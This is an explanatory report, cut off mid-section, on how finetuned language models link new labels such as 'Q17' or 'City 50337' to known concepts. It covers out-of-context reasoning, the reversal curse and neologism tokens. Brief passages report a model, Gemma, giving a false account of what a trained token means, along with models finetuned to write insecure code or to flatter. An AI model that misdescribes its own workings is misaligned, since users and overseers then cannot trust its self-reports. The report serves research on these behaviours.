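# How finetuned language models generalise to new names for concepts, and whether training data can explain it

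## Training stages, new names and the question of source

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers can finetune a trained model by training it further on a small dataset of their own. That dataset may contain names that appeared in no earlier training text, such as an arbitrary code for a city or the name of an invented function. After finetuning, the model can often answer questions about what the name refers to, including questions whose answers are not in the dataset. Researchers study how far this ability extends and how it works. They also study where the content of these answers came from, because a finetuned model has gone through several rounds of training on very different texts, and more than one round could be the source.

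### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest round of training, the model predicts each next word in a very large general corpus, mostly web pages, books, papers and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually followed slightly more probable. Nobody labels the facts in the corpus, but a model learns to complete "Lisbon lies on the river" with "Tagus" because many documents contain that sentence or a similar one.

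The next stage is midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final, targeted training that mixes general text with data more specialised than the pretraining corpus (code, mathematics, texts in the form of instructions). In continued pretraining, by contrast, developers switch entirely to the specialised data. Some midtraining data are synthetic documents, which a model writes in the style of pretraining text to teach a chosen fact. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term "midtraining" first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

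Finetuning comes last and uses the least data. Developers usually finetune a model for public release in several steps, which they call post-training. They train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Experiments on new names usually need only the simplest step, next-word prediction on example documents or dialogues.

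Open models such as Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE use far more data in pretraining than in midtraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a fragment of one), 100 billion of midtraining, and a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of midtraining. Finetuning experiments use far less data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) used 25,225 training examples per model to teach models about unknown cities. If each example were 50 tokens long, the whole set would amount to about one token for every five million in Olmo 3's pretraining.

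The training stages differ more in order and size than in content. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning like those used in finetuning, along with material meant to improve answers to general-knowledge questions. A fact that a finetuned model produces may therefore come from pretraining, midtraining or both. Investigators can search for the source in Olmo 3's case, because its developers released the data for every stage. Most models with public weights are released without their pretraining data, so investigators have to rely on indirect evidence.

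### Information in the prompt and information in the weights

A model's answer depends on its prompt, which is the text it is given, and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If the prompt contains the sentence "Q17 is Lisbon", the model can use that sentence directly, and anyone who reads the prompt can see where the information came from. Researchers call this use of instructions and examples in the prompt in-context learning. Each training document changed many of the weights by small amounts, and nobody can inspect the weights to find the sentence from which the model learned a given fact.

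Out-of-context generalisation is a model's use of information from its training data, rather than from the prompt, to answer questions that the training data did not answer. Papers usually call it out-of-context reasoning, or OOCR. The adjective comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who used the term "out-of-context learning" in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the adjective and defined out-of-context reasoning as the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them at test time, even though those facts are not directly related to the prompt.

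They also gave a more exact version of the definition. Let *x* be a prompt and *d* a training document, related in a way that takes a real understanding of both to notice. A model *M* reasons out of context if *d* influences its output *M*(*x*), meaning that *M* would not have given that output if its training data had contained neither *d* nor any other document with the same information. Applying the definition therefore requires a claim about a training run that did not take place, which accounts for much of the difficulty in tracing answers to their sources.

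Berglund and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that replies in German to a question in English. The prompt might include an instruction to reply in German. The finetuning data might have contained this very prompt with a German reply, which the model reproduces. Or the prompt might only ask how the assistant of a company named Latent AI would respond, while one finetuning document states that Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and another states that Pangolin answers in German. The output is the same in every case, so it is impossible to tell from the output alone which process produced it. Only the third case is out-of-context reasoning, and Berglund and colleagues went on to test it with a set of invented chatbots.

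Some researchers now use the phrase more broadly, for any conclusion a model reaches through reasoning it does not write out, even when all the facts come from pretraining. The case of new names requires the narrower sense, in which the finetuning data contain a necessary part of the answer.

### A city called Q17

The example used throughout is invented, and is close to the unknown cities of *Connecting the Dots*. A developer finetunes a model on several thousand short statements of a single type, such as "Q17 is about 3,900 km from Moscow", "Q17 is about 3,800 km from Cairo" and "Q17 is about 5,400 km from New York". The statements contain nothing else about Q17, and never include the words "Lisbon", "Portugal" or "Tagus". The developer then asks the model which river Q17 stands on, in a prompt that includes none of these statements. The distances fit Lisbon, so the right answer is the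 Tagus.

The statements reveal where Q17 is only when combined. The distance from Moscow places Q17 somewhere on a circle centred on Moscow. The distance from Cairo gives a second circle, which crosses the first in at most two points, and the distance from New York determines which point is Q17.

*Connecting the Dots* describes this kind of task in general terms and calls the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. One procedure, φ<sub>T</sub>, generates the training documents from a hidden value *z*, and another, φ<sub>E</sub>, generates the test questions from the same *z*. Here *z* is the identity of the city, φ<sub>T</sub> generates the distances, and φ<sub>E</sub> generates the question about the river. Because the questions differ in form from the documents, a model can do well on them only if it has learned *z*. It also needs skills and knowledge from pretraining, as Treutlein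 and colleagues specify in their set-up, because the distances don't include the river's name.

The example uses two of their precautions. First, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, because a few close neighbours would make the task trivial. Second, they added noise to the distances, because exact figures might match something in the pretraining text. Without the noise, a model that had memorised a table of distances from Lisbon could recognise the figures instead of inferring a location.

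Asking about the river is better than asking about the country, because a model that placed Q17 slightly too far north could name the right country but the wrong river. Porto is also in Portugal, less than 300 km north of Lisbon, but it stands on the Douro.

### Three kinds of new name

Q17 is an arbitrary label that the finetuning data never explicitly define. The model has to infer its meaning by combining many examples.

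A name given by definition is a new label that a training document explicitly equates with something known. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used such definitions in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In one of their formats, a definition states that "xyz" refers to Cleopatra. They point out that a later question about xyz makes sense only with data from outside the prompt. The same is true of Q17, but for xyz a single remembered sentence supplies the whole link.

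A name is absent from finetuning if it refers to the learned concept but never occurs in the finetuning data, as with a synonym or the ordinary word for a trained behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues finetuned models on examples of insecure code. The examples showed the behaviour without describing it, yet the models afterwards produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Finetuning introduced no new label, so the models must have learned the word "insecure" from earlier text. This leaves the question of how training on the behaviour led them to apply the word to their own output.

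This division into three kinds is specific to this report. Published work tends to group the cases differently. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), for instance, uses the term "inductive out-of-context reasoning" both for models that describe their own trained behaviour and for models that recover a hidden value. A single exchange can also involve more than one kind. The question "What is the usual name of Q17?" contains a name whose meaning the model inferred from examples, and the correct answer, "Lisbon", is a name that did not appear in finetuning.

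### Two explanations of one answer

Suppose the finetuned model does answer "the Tagus". One possible explanation is that it memorised the finetuning data and is reproducing or looking up specific training examples. That would be enough to answer "How far is Q17 from Moscow?" if that pair was in the dataset. The alternative is that finetuning tied Q17 to a concept the model already had, and the answer draws on what it learned about Lisbon in pretraining or midtraining.

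The appeal to earlier knowledge has a broader doctrine behind it, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that later training only brings this to the surface. Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving through a substantial amount of later training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the dispute measurable. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when the program may use the model's weights:

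*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P*<sub>θ</sub> on *T* ≥ δ }

Here *T* is the task, δ the score, θ the weights and *P* the program. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. A size of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks.

The same way of counting suggests that finetuning needs to add very little information to link Q17 to Lisbon. Picking out one city among ten thousand takes fewer than 14 bits, whereas the facts that become available once the link exists would fill many pages. But comparing these quantities does not establish where the knowledge came from. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that models fresh from pretraining can need programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, and that post-training shortens those programs by several orders of magnitude.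 Post-training evidently makes knowledge much easier to use, even where it adds little knowledge.

For Q17, the two explanations can both be partly true. The question about the river takes two steps, from Q17 to Lisbon and from Lisbon to the Tagus. The first step must come from finetuning, since the label meant nothing before, and the second must come from earlier text, since the finetuning data mention no rivers. If the developer removed the distance statements, nothing in the training data would connect Q17 with any city. If the developer instead removed every earlier text that puts Lisbon on the Tagus, the model might still place Q17 correctly but be unable to name the river.

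Even the link depends in part on earlier text, because a model can't use a distance from Moscow to locate a city unless it has learned where Moscow is. A model may also answer different questions in different ways. For example, it could recall the distance to Moscow from a memorised example, but identify the river using what it knows about Lisbon.

An experimenter's choice of facts affects how much a model's answers depend on finetuning rather than pretraining. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned models on fictitious knowledge, such as an invented function that always returns the same value, so that the finetuning documents were the only possible source of that value. (Pretraining still supplied English and the idea of a function.) Berglund and colleagues listed the opposite situation among their limitations, because the largest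 model they tested was already familiar with tasks such as answering in German and could do them without examples in the finetuning data. Q17 combines a link that is new in finetuning with a city that already appeared often in pretraining.

Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples that caused a particular model output. If an attribution is correct, a model trained without those examples would no longer produce the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) lists, as one use of attribution, checking whether a model is generalising from its finetuning data or relying on what it learned in pretraining. For the question about Q17's river, a complete attribution would have to include both the distance statements and the pretraining texts that place Lisbon on the Tagus.

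## What finetuned models can do with a new name

A finetuned model can sometimes answer questions about a city under a new name, such as which river Q17 stands on. Its success depends on how the training data introduced the name and on the direction of the question. Models trained only on a city's distances from other places have identified famous cities. But a model that has learned "A is B", where A and B are names, often fails when given B and asked for A.

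### Names inferred from examples

In the Locations task of *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They drew new random numbers for each training run so that no one string could bias the results. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another place, usually one of 500 known cities. The researchers added at most 200 km of noise to the distances and rounded them to the nearest 100 km. They finetuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and five of GPT-4, then asked the models about the cities behind the labels.

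Excluding refusals, the GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time on average. The nearest equivalent to the Tagus question was about food, with one dish from the right country and four from nearby countries as options. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4 did much better on most of these questions, and its typical error in predicting distances to new cities was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5.

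These scores would mean little if a model tended to answer "Paris" for any unidentified city, so the experimenters compared them with baselines. For free-text questions, the baseline was how often the finetuned model gave each answer regardless of which label the question contained. For multiple-choice questions, it was the model's score before finetuning. When France is listed with its own neighbours, even a model that hasn't been finetuned tends to pick it, because it lies in the middle of the group. The experimenters therefore used the countries around Belgium, including France, as the options. The finetuned models still beat the baselines.

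Two features of the design made the task easier. Every training example and test question opened with the same instruction, which said that a GPS company encodes real cities with IDs and that the assistant has access to their real names. The models were therefore told that each label stood for a city and only had to infer which one. The experimenters also chose the hidden cities because they were very well known. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Similarly, a model trained on distances from a small town near Lisbon would probably answer "Lisbon".

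Even for famous cities, the models did not infer everything that followed from a label's meaning. Their distance predictions were less accurate for places within 2,000 km of the hidden city, a range that the training data left out. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing numbers unlike those they had trained on.

In the Functions task, each label was a string of six random letters, such as "rkadzu", that stood for one of 19 simple arithmetic functions. A typical training example showed a short program that applied the function to a number, together with the result. If rkadzu(19) gives 6, the function might divide by three and round down, but many others fit too, so the models had to combine examples. After training, they could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, and they handled unusual ones such as *x* + 883, but they struggled with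 functions that both multiply and add. When a question required applying one function to the output of another, the models beat the baseline by only 6%, even though their training included such combinations of other functions.

The Coins task shows that a model can hold information it does not state correctly. Each training example recorded a single toss of a labelled coin. In half of the runs the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and in the other half 80%. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. When asked which bias a coin had, all the models preferred the answer 0.8, but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

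Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the training examples in the prompt, up to 200 at a time, without finetuning it. On the city and coin tasks it did no better than the baseline, and it improved little or not at all between 10 and 200 examples. On the function task it beat the baseline but did worse than the finetuned models. They conclude that the finetuned models probably worked out the hidden values during training, because a model that can't combine the examples when they are in its prompt is unlikely to recall them from memory and combine them while it answers. The comparison is limited because they did not let the model write out its reasoning or try to find better prompts. With examples of the city task in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but not as well as finetuned models.

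*Out-of-Context Abduction* tested the reverse problem, in which the model saw examples of a behaviour and had to supply the name. Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, with no examples of their behaviour. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. Each test prompt contained a conversation in which the model appeared to have behaved like one of the chatbots, followed by a question about the model's name and behaviour.

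After at least one German reply, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin in at least 84% of cases. Without any examples it already gave that name 49% of the time, so the German replies raised the rate by at least 35 percentage points. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and after replies full of words beginning with vowels it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before. GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Axolotl and Albatross take more tokens than Pangolin, and Imran and colleagues considered whether this made them harder to produce. But name length can't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more accurately than the other chatbots' behaviour.

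In a further experiment, Imran and colleagues put the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. They finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with a vowel. A model already finetuned on the descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while a model without that finetuning needed all seven. The first model's tendency to call itself Axolotl initially rose, then declined, and by the sixth round had fallen below its starting level, even though the behaviour had grown stronger. The later training may have erased part of what the model had learned about the name. In both experiments, the finetuning data stated what each name meant, unlike the data for City 50337, so the models only had to find the description that fitted the examples.

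### Names given by definition

A model that is given a definition doesn't have to infer what the new name means, but it still has to connect the definition with questions that appear in other documents. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, an early version of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model does this and whether it learns which definitions to trust. They started with 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random strings. Many of the strings also had a definition, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "xyz" is the new name and "qwerty" is a meaningless tag. One tag always marked correct definitions and another marked false ones. A false definition might equate "abc" with Socrates, while the questions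 and answers about abc described a nineteenth-century British king.

They finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage contained definitions and question-answer pairs, always as separate documents. Correct definitions helped the model answer new questions about the same strings, and false ones made its answers slightly worse. The second stage contained only definitions of new strings, half with one tag and half with the other. Nothing in this stage showed which definitions were correct, yet the model answered more questions as though a definition were true when it carried the tag that had marked correct definitions in the first stage. The difference was larger for the question "What is the name of xyz?", a type that never appeared in training.

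Besides the pairs themselves, the model had therefore learned from the first stage how much to rely on a definition of a certain form. When the tags were right for 95% of the people in the first stage, the tag influenced the model more than whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers about that person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this comes from training in small batches, which favours weights for which different batches call for similar changes. After the first stage, a change that makes a trusted definition more probable would also shift the answers to related questions. In support of this, the effect weakened as they increased the batch size and practically disappeared when every update used the whole dataset.

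Unlike the models in the city experiments, their model never named the person described by a string's questions and answers when the string had a false definition. For example, the facts about a string falsely defined as Socrates pointed to a king, but the model did not work out which one. This test was much harder than the one with City 50337, because the model was small, the definition contradicted the facts, and there were at most six facts about each person, whereas Treutlein and colleagues gave their models about 5,000 examples per city.

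Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could act on a definition. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin, and then asked it how each chatbot would respond to a question. When they trained the model on 300 identical copies of each description, its accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Without paraphrases, adding examples of other chatbots performing their own tasks did not help. Even when only a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases, the finetuned model did better than the model before finetuning.

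The score of 17% understates how well the models remembered the definitions. When asked only to describe what a chatbot does, even the smallest models eventually answered almost perfectly. Acting on the description was much harder, partly because some tasks required knowledge that a model might lack. For example, one chatbot replied with a country's international calling code, so a model could understand the description and still fail because it didn't know Zimbabwe's.

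In a harder version, the question referred only to "Latent's AI assistant", so the model also had to recall which chatbot the company made. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. Berglund and colleagues still see out-of-context reasoning here because, with one of their prompts, GPT-3 replied to most questions in German, which has no other explanation.

A definition can also affect later training. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning to write film reviews, rewarding positive reviews slightly and German ones about ten times as much. The prompt was in English and didn't mention the reward for German. Models previously trained on descriptions of the German-speaking Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models without that earlier training never learned to reply in German.

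### Names absent from finetuning

The cities, functions and coins all had labels, which gave the models something to attach their knowledge to. In the Mixture of Functions task, *Connecting the Dots* removed the labels. The experimenters picked two of five functions for each model, for example *x* − 1 and 3*x*. Each training example contained three input-output pairs from one of the two, with no name and no hint that two functions were involved. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but they were much worse at describing the functions. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of options, they did better than the baseline but still poorly. They also gave the correct number of functions more often than the baseline.

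In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues had more success with behaviours that have an ordinary name, such as insecure coding, which their models could describe. Technical writing often discusses insecure code, but hardly any text discusses the pair *x* − 1 and 3*x* as a unit. This may be why models name insecure coding more easily, though no experiment has compared the two directly. A model can also connect its training with a wider concept without naming it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes a model that Betley and colleagues trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and that then generally behaved as though it were living in that century.

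A model's descriptions of itself can follow its actual behaviour, at least if it has been trained to predict that behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. When the paper changed a model's behaviour, the model's predictions changed too. This is some evidence that a model that calls its code insecure is not just repeating a stock phrase.

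An alias raises a different problem. Pretraining has usually already linked the two names, and the question is whether a fact taught under one of them is available under the other. Researchers study this in work on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. (A similar question arises when a model learns a fact in one language and has to answer in another.) The RippleEdits benchmark, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), includes a test of subject aliases. If an edit replaces the object *o* in the fact (*e*, *r*, *o*) with a new object *o*\*, the model should also give *o*\* for every alias *e*′ of the subject:

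(*e*, *r*, *o*) → (*e*, *r*, *o*\*) implies (*e*′, *r*, *o*) → (*e*′, *r*, *o*\*)

In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), a model edited to give the musician Prince a new sibling should name the same sibling for the alias Prince Roger Nelson. Its answer about his mother should stay the same. Without this second condition, an edit that disturbed everything the model knew about Prince might also pass the test. *UniEdit* (2025) adds tests in which the answer itself has an alias and tests that reverse the relation.

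In a recent test on RippleEdits, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 edits to several models and scored the consequences only for edits that first passed a check. Between 18 and 99 edits passed, depending on the model and method, so a high alias score may describe a small and unusually easy group of edits. Even among these, the models kept other facts about the subject correct only 41% to 73% of the time. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on questions that combine the edited fact with another one, and worse still as the number of steps increases, so aliases do not seem to be the hardest part of the benchmark.

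### Questions in the reverse direction

The most thoroughly documented failure is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues came across in their chatbot work. After finetuning on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not become more likely to produce his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". This also happens with real people. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the well-known example of models that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often can't say who her son is.

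*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse as a model's failure, after training on a fact A *R* B, to predict A from B under the inverse relation *R*<sup>−1</sup>. If *R* is "is the mother of", for example, *R*<sup>−1</sup> is "is the child of". The usual summary, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", is too loose because swapping the words can produce a sentence that doesn't follow from the original. For instance, "Lisbon is a city" does not imply that a city is Lisbon.

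Next-word prediction partly explains the reversal curse. Training on "Q17 is Lisbon" makes "Lisbon" more probable after "Q17 is", but it never teaches the model to produce "Q17" after "Lisbon". Some newer training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in, and models trained this way do better on reversed questions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared such methods on four benchmarks and found that they worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions separately, not as one fact that could be read either way. The improvement therefore comes from teaching the model both directions.

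Word order has the same effect for names given by definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, string and person. When the string came after the person, as in "Cleopatra xyz", the definitions did not help the model say who xyz was. A developer who wants a model to answer both "Which city is Q17?" and "What is the code for Lisbon?" should therefore write definitions in both directions.

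Reversal may be less of a problem for names inferred from examples. In the Functions task, models were trained on inputs followed by outputs, but they could also recover an input from an output and name the label for a given function. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that this works because the functions are simple and the models learned to invert them in pretraining. An arbitrary link between two names has no such rule to invert. Question format can also hide the problem. The reversed questions about cities, such as which of five labels is in France, list all the labels as options, so a model can check each one in the direction it has learned.

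### Questions that take two steps

Even when a model knows both facts in a chain, such as Q17 to Lisbon to the Tagus, it often fails to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, and its survey of earlier work reports that the failures vary with the subject and setting.

Recent experiments with small or purpose-built models have not closed the gap. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial corpus containing two-step questions whose middle term appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, answered almost none of them, and two looped designs, which pass information through the same layers more than once, did no better. They then built a looped model that feeds the middle term into its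 second pass as if it were a word in the input. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly, but only when trained to predict only the answers. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell. After the fall, the model could still recall both facts but failed at the second step.

Combining facts is hard for language models even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put three birth years and three statements that two people were born in the same year into the prompt, and asked for a birth year that took two steps to find. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

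These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and all of them had to answer without writing out their reasoning. If a model can first write "Q17 is Lisbon", the second step becomes an ordinary question about Lisbon. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested two-step questions using facts included in the finetuning data. Its method, which trains a model to reason through intermediate states, was almost as accurate as having models write out their reasoning. It beat the other methods without written reasoning by more than 20%.

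Pretraining may explain how the models in *Connecting the Dots* answered questions about food without writing out any intermediate steps. Many texts mention Paris as a link to some other fact, so it is unlike the middle terms that the models of Zhang and Chen failed on. Alternatively, finetuning may have given "City 50337" an internal representation close to that of Paris, much as researchers can train an embedding (the vector that represents a word at a network's input) for a new word. The question would then take only one step. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither advantage applied to the chatbot called "Latent's AI assistant", because both the company and Pangolin were new, and the models mostly failed.

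### Which names transfer

Finetuned models use a new name most reliably when they learn it from a definition, as long as the training texts paraphrase the definition and put the name first, and the question uses the name. Even small models can then repeat what the definition says, although the models of 2023 were poor at acting on it. Models can also infer what a name means from examples and apply it just as widely, to facts absent from the finetuning data, but the successes involve famous cities and simple functions, with hundreds or thousands of examples each. For little-known places and more complicated functions, models tend to give a more familiar answer or fail to give a correct one.

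Results are least predictable for names that were absent from finetuning. Models can apply a common description such as "insecure" to their own behaviour, but they describe an unnamed pair of functions badly, and the evidence on aliases comes mostly from edits that had already passed a test. For every kind of name, models trained only to go from an arbitrary label to a known concept do not reliably go from the concept back to the label. They also do not reliably combine two new facts unless they can write down the intermediate step.

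## How a new name reaches an existing concept in the network

A model that treats City 50337 as Paris must somehow connect the label to the information it already stores about Paris. Researchers have studied this connection by limiting what training can change, by comparing a model before and after finetuning, and by examining networks small enough to analyse exactly with mathematics. Their work has produced four accounts of what finetuning does.

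All four refer to the parts of a transformer. The network turns each token into an embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a few dozen layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers use the term "activations" for the vectors inside the network. The final activation determines the probability of each possible next token.

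### Training only the name

The most restrictive way to teach a model a new name is to train only the embedding of that name. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary, initialised its embedding with that of an unrelated word, and froze all the other parameters.

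The training data consisted of ordinary questions, such as "How do I get promoted?", with "Give me a ~wrong answer" added, where "~wrong" is the new token. The model receives only the token's vector, so the letters are just for human readers. Each question came with a chosen response that showed the intended behaviour and a rejected response typical of the unmodified model, but the data never described the behaviour.

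Plain next-word prediction on the chosen responses worked fairly well, but a loss that also used the rejected ones worked better. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model and spelled out this loss, which comes to:

ℒ = −log σ(β(Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ<sub>r</sub>)) − log σ(βΔ<sub>c</sub>)

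Δ<sub>c</sub> is the rise in the log-probability of the chosen response compared with the original model, and Δ<sub>r</sub> is the same for the rejected response. The function σ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. By itself, it would allow the model to make both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell by a larger factor. The second term prevents this by rewarding a rise in the chosen response's own probability.

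Hewitt and colleagues trained one token for each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and single-sentence answers. On average, a token closed 92% of the gap between the original model's behaviour and the training responses. Six tokens closed between 95% and 105% of the gap, and the token for long answers closed 36%. When the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead of training an embedding, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on five of the behaviours.

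The model could also describe what a new token meant, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalisation. According to the model, ~wrong answers had "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The model could be making up a plausible description, so they replaced the token in the prompt with the description and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Descriptions that another model had compiled from the answers to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the tokens themselves. The most common one-word synonym for each token closed 25% on average.

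One synonym worked for no obvious reason. When asked for synonyms for the token for single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different and larger model, fell from 37 to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to the models but not to people. Gemma had explained its choice by falsely claiming that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". A model can therefore produce a word that has the right effect while giving a false account of what the token means.

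Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the embeddings the tokens started with. The token for overusing the word "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect on behaviour. The token for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Plug-in evaluation is a useful check because it shows how little of the learned behaviour some of these words capture.

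Freezing the model partly shows where its behaviour with a new word comes from. When a developer finetunes all the weights, new knowledge could end up in any of them. In neologism learning, training changes only a single vector, which had 4,096 numbers in the model that Park and colleagues used. The frozen model must already have been able to flatter or refuse, and training found an input that brings out the behaviour. The words of a self-description must also come from the frozen weights, because the training data contained no descriptions. This reasoning is less certain for fine details, because a vector of several thousand numbers can hold more than a pointer to one concept. It also doesn't show which stage of training produced the ability. Google had already trained Gemma-3-4B-IT to follow instructions, so the ability could have come from pretraining or any later stage.

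In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to logical relations. They added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only those tokens' embeddings, using yes-or-no questions such as "Is *a* < *b*?". They then tested the models on pairs whose answers followed from the training pairs. For example, after learning that *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, a model should accept *a* < *c* and reject *b* < *a*.

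With the minimum training data, the results were inconclusive. Average accuracy was 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing but above the 0.39 expected from a model that only reproduced the balance of answers in its training data. For the relation <, all the training pairs were true, and Llama accepted almost every new pair, including *b* < *a*. Shaki and colleagues then added examples of the relation's other properties, including false pairs. Llama's average accuracy rose to 0.65 and Mistral's to 0.60, compared with a baseline of 0.49.

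Accuracy was higher for tokens that were further apart in the order. For questions such as whether *a* < *c*, Llama scored 0.61 when the tokens were two places apart and 0.9 when they were nine places apart. A model that chained the training pairs together would do worse over longer distances, so the pattern suggests that Llama placed the tokens along a scale, as it may do with numbers. Averaged over ten runs, the tokens' embeddings formed a curve that resembled the one for the numbers 0 to 99. The curve did not appear in single runs, so the evidence that Llama reused its representation of numbers is weak.

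Llama also learned that *a* = *b* implies *b* = *a*. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is". But their questions contain both names, so they don't test whether the model can produce one name when given only the other.

### A constant steering vector

Most experiments on new names change more than an embedding. Many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two small matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *W*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes:

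*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

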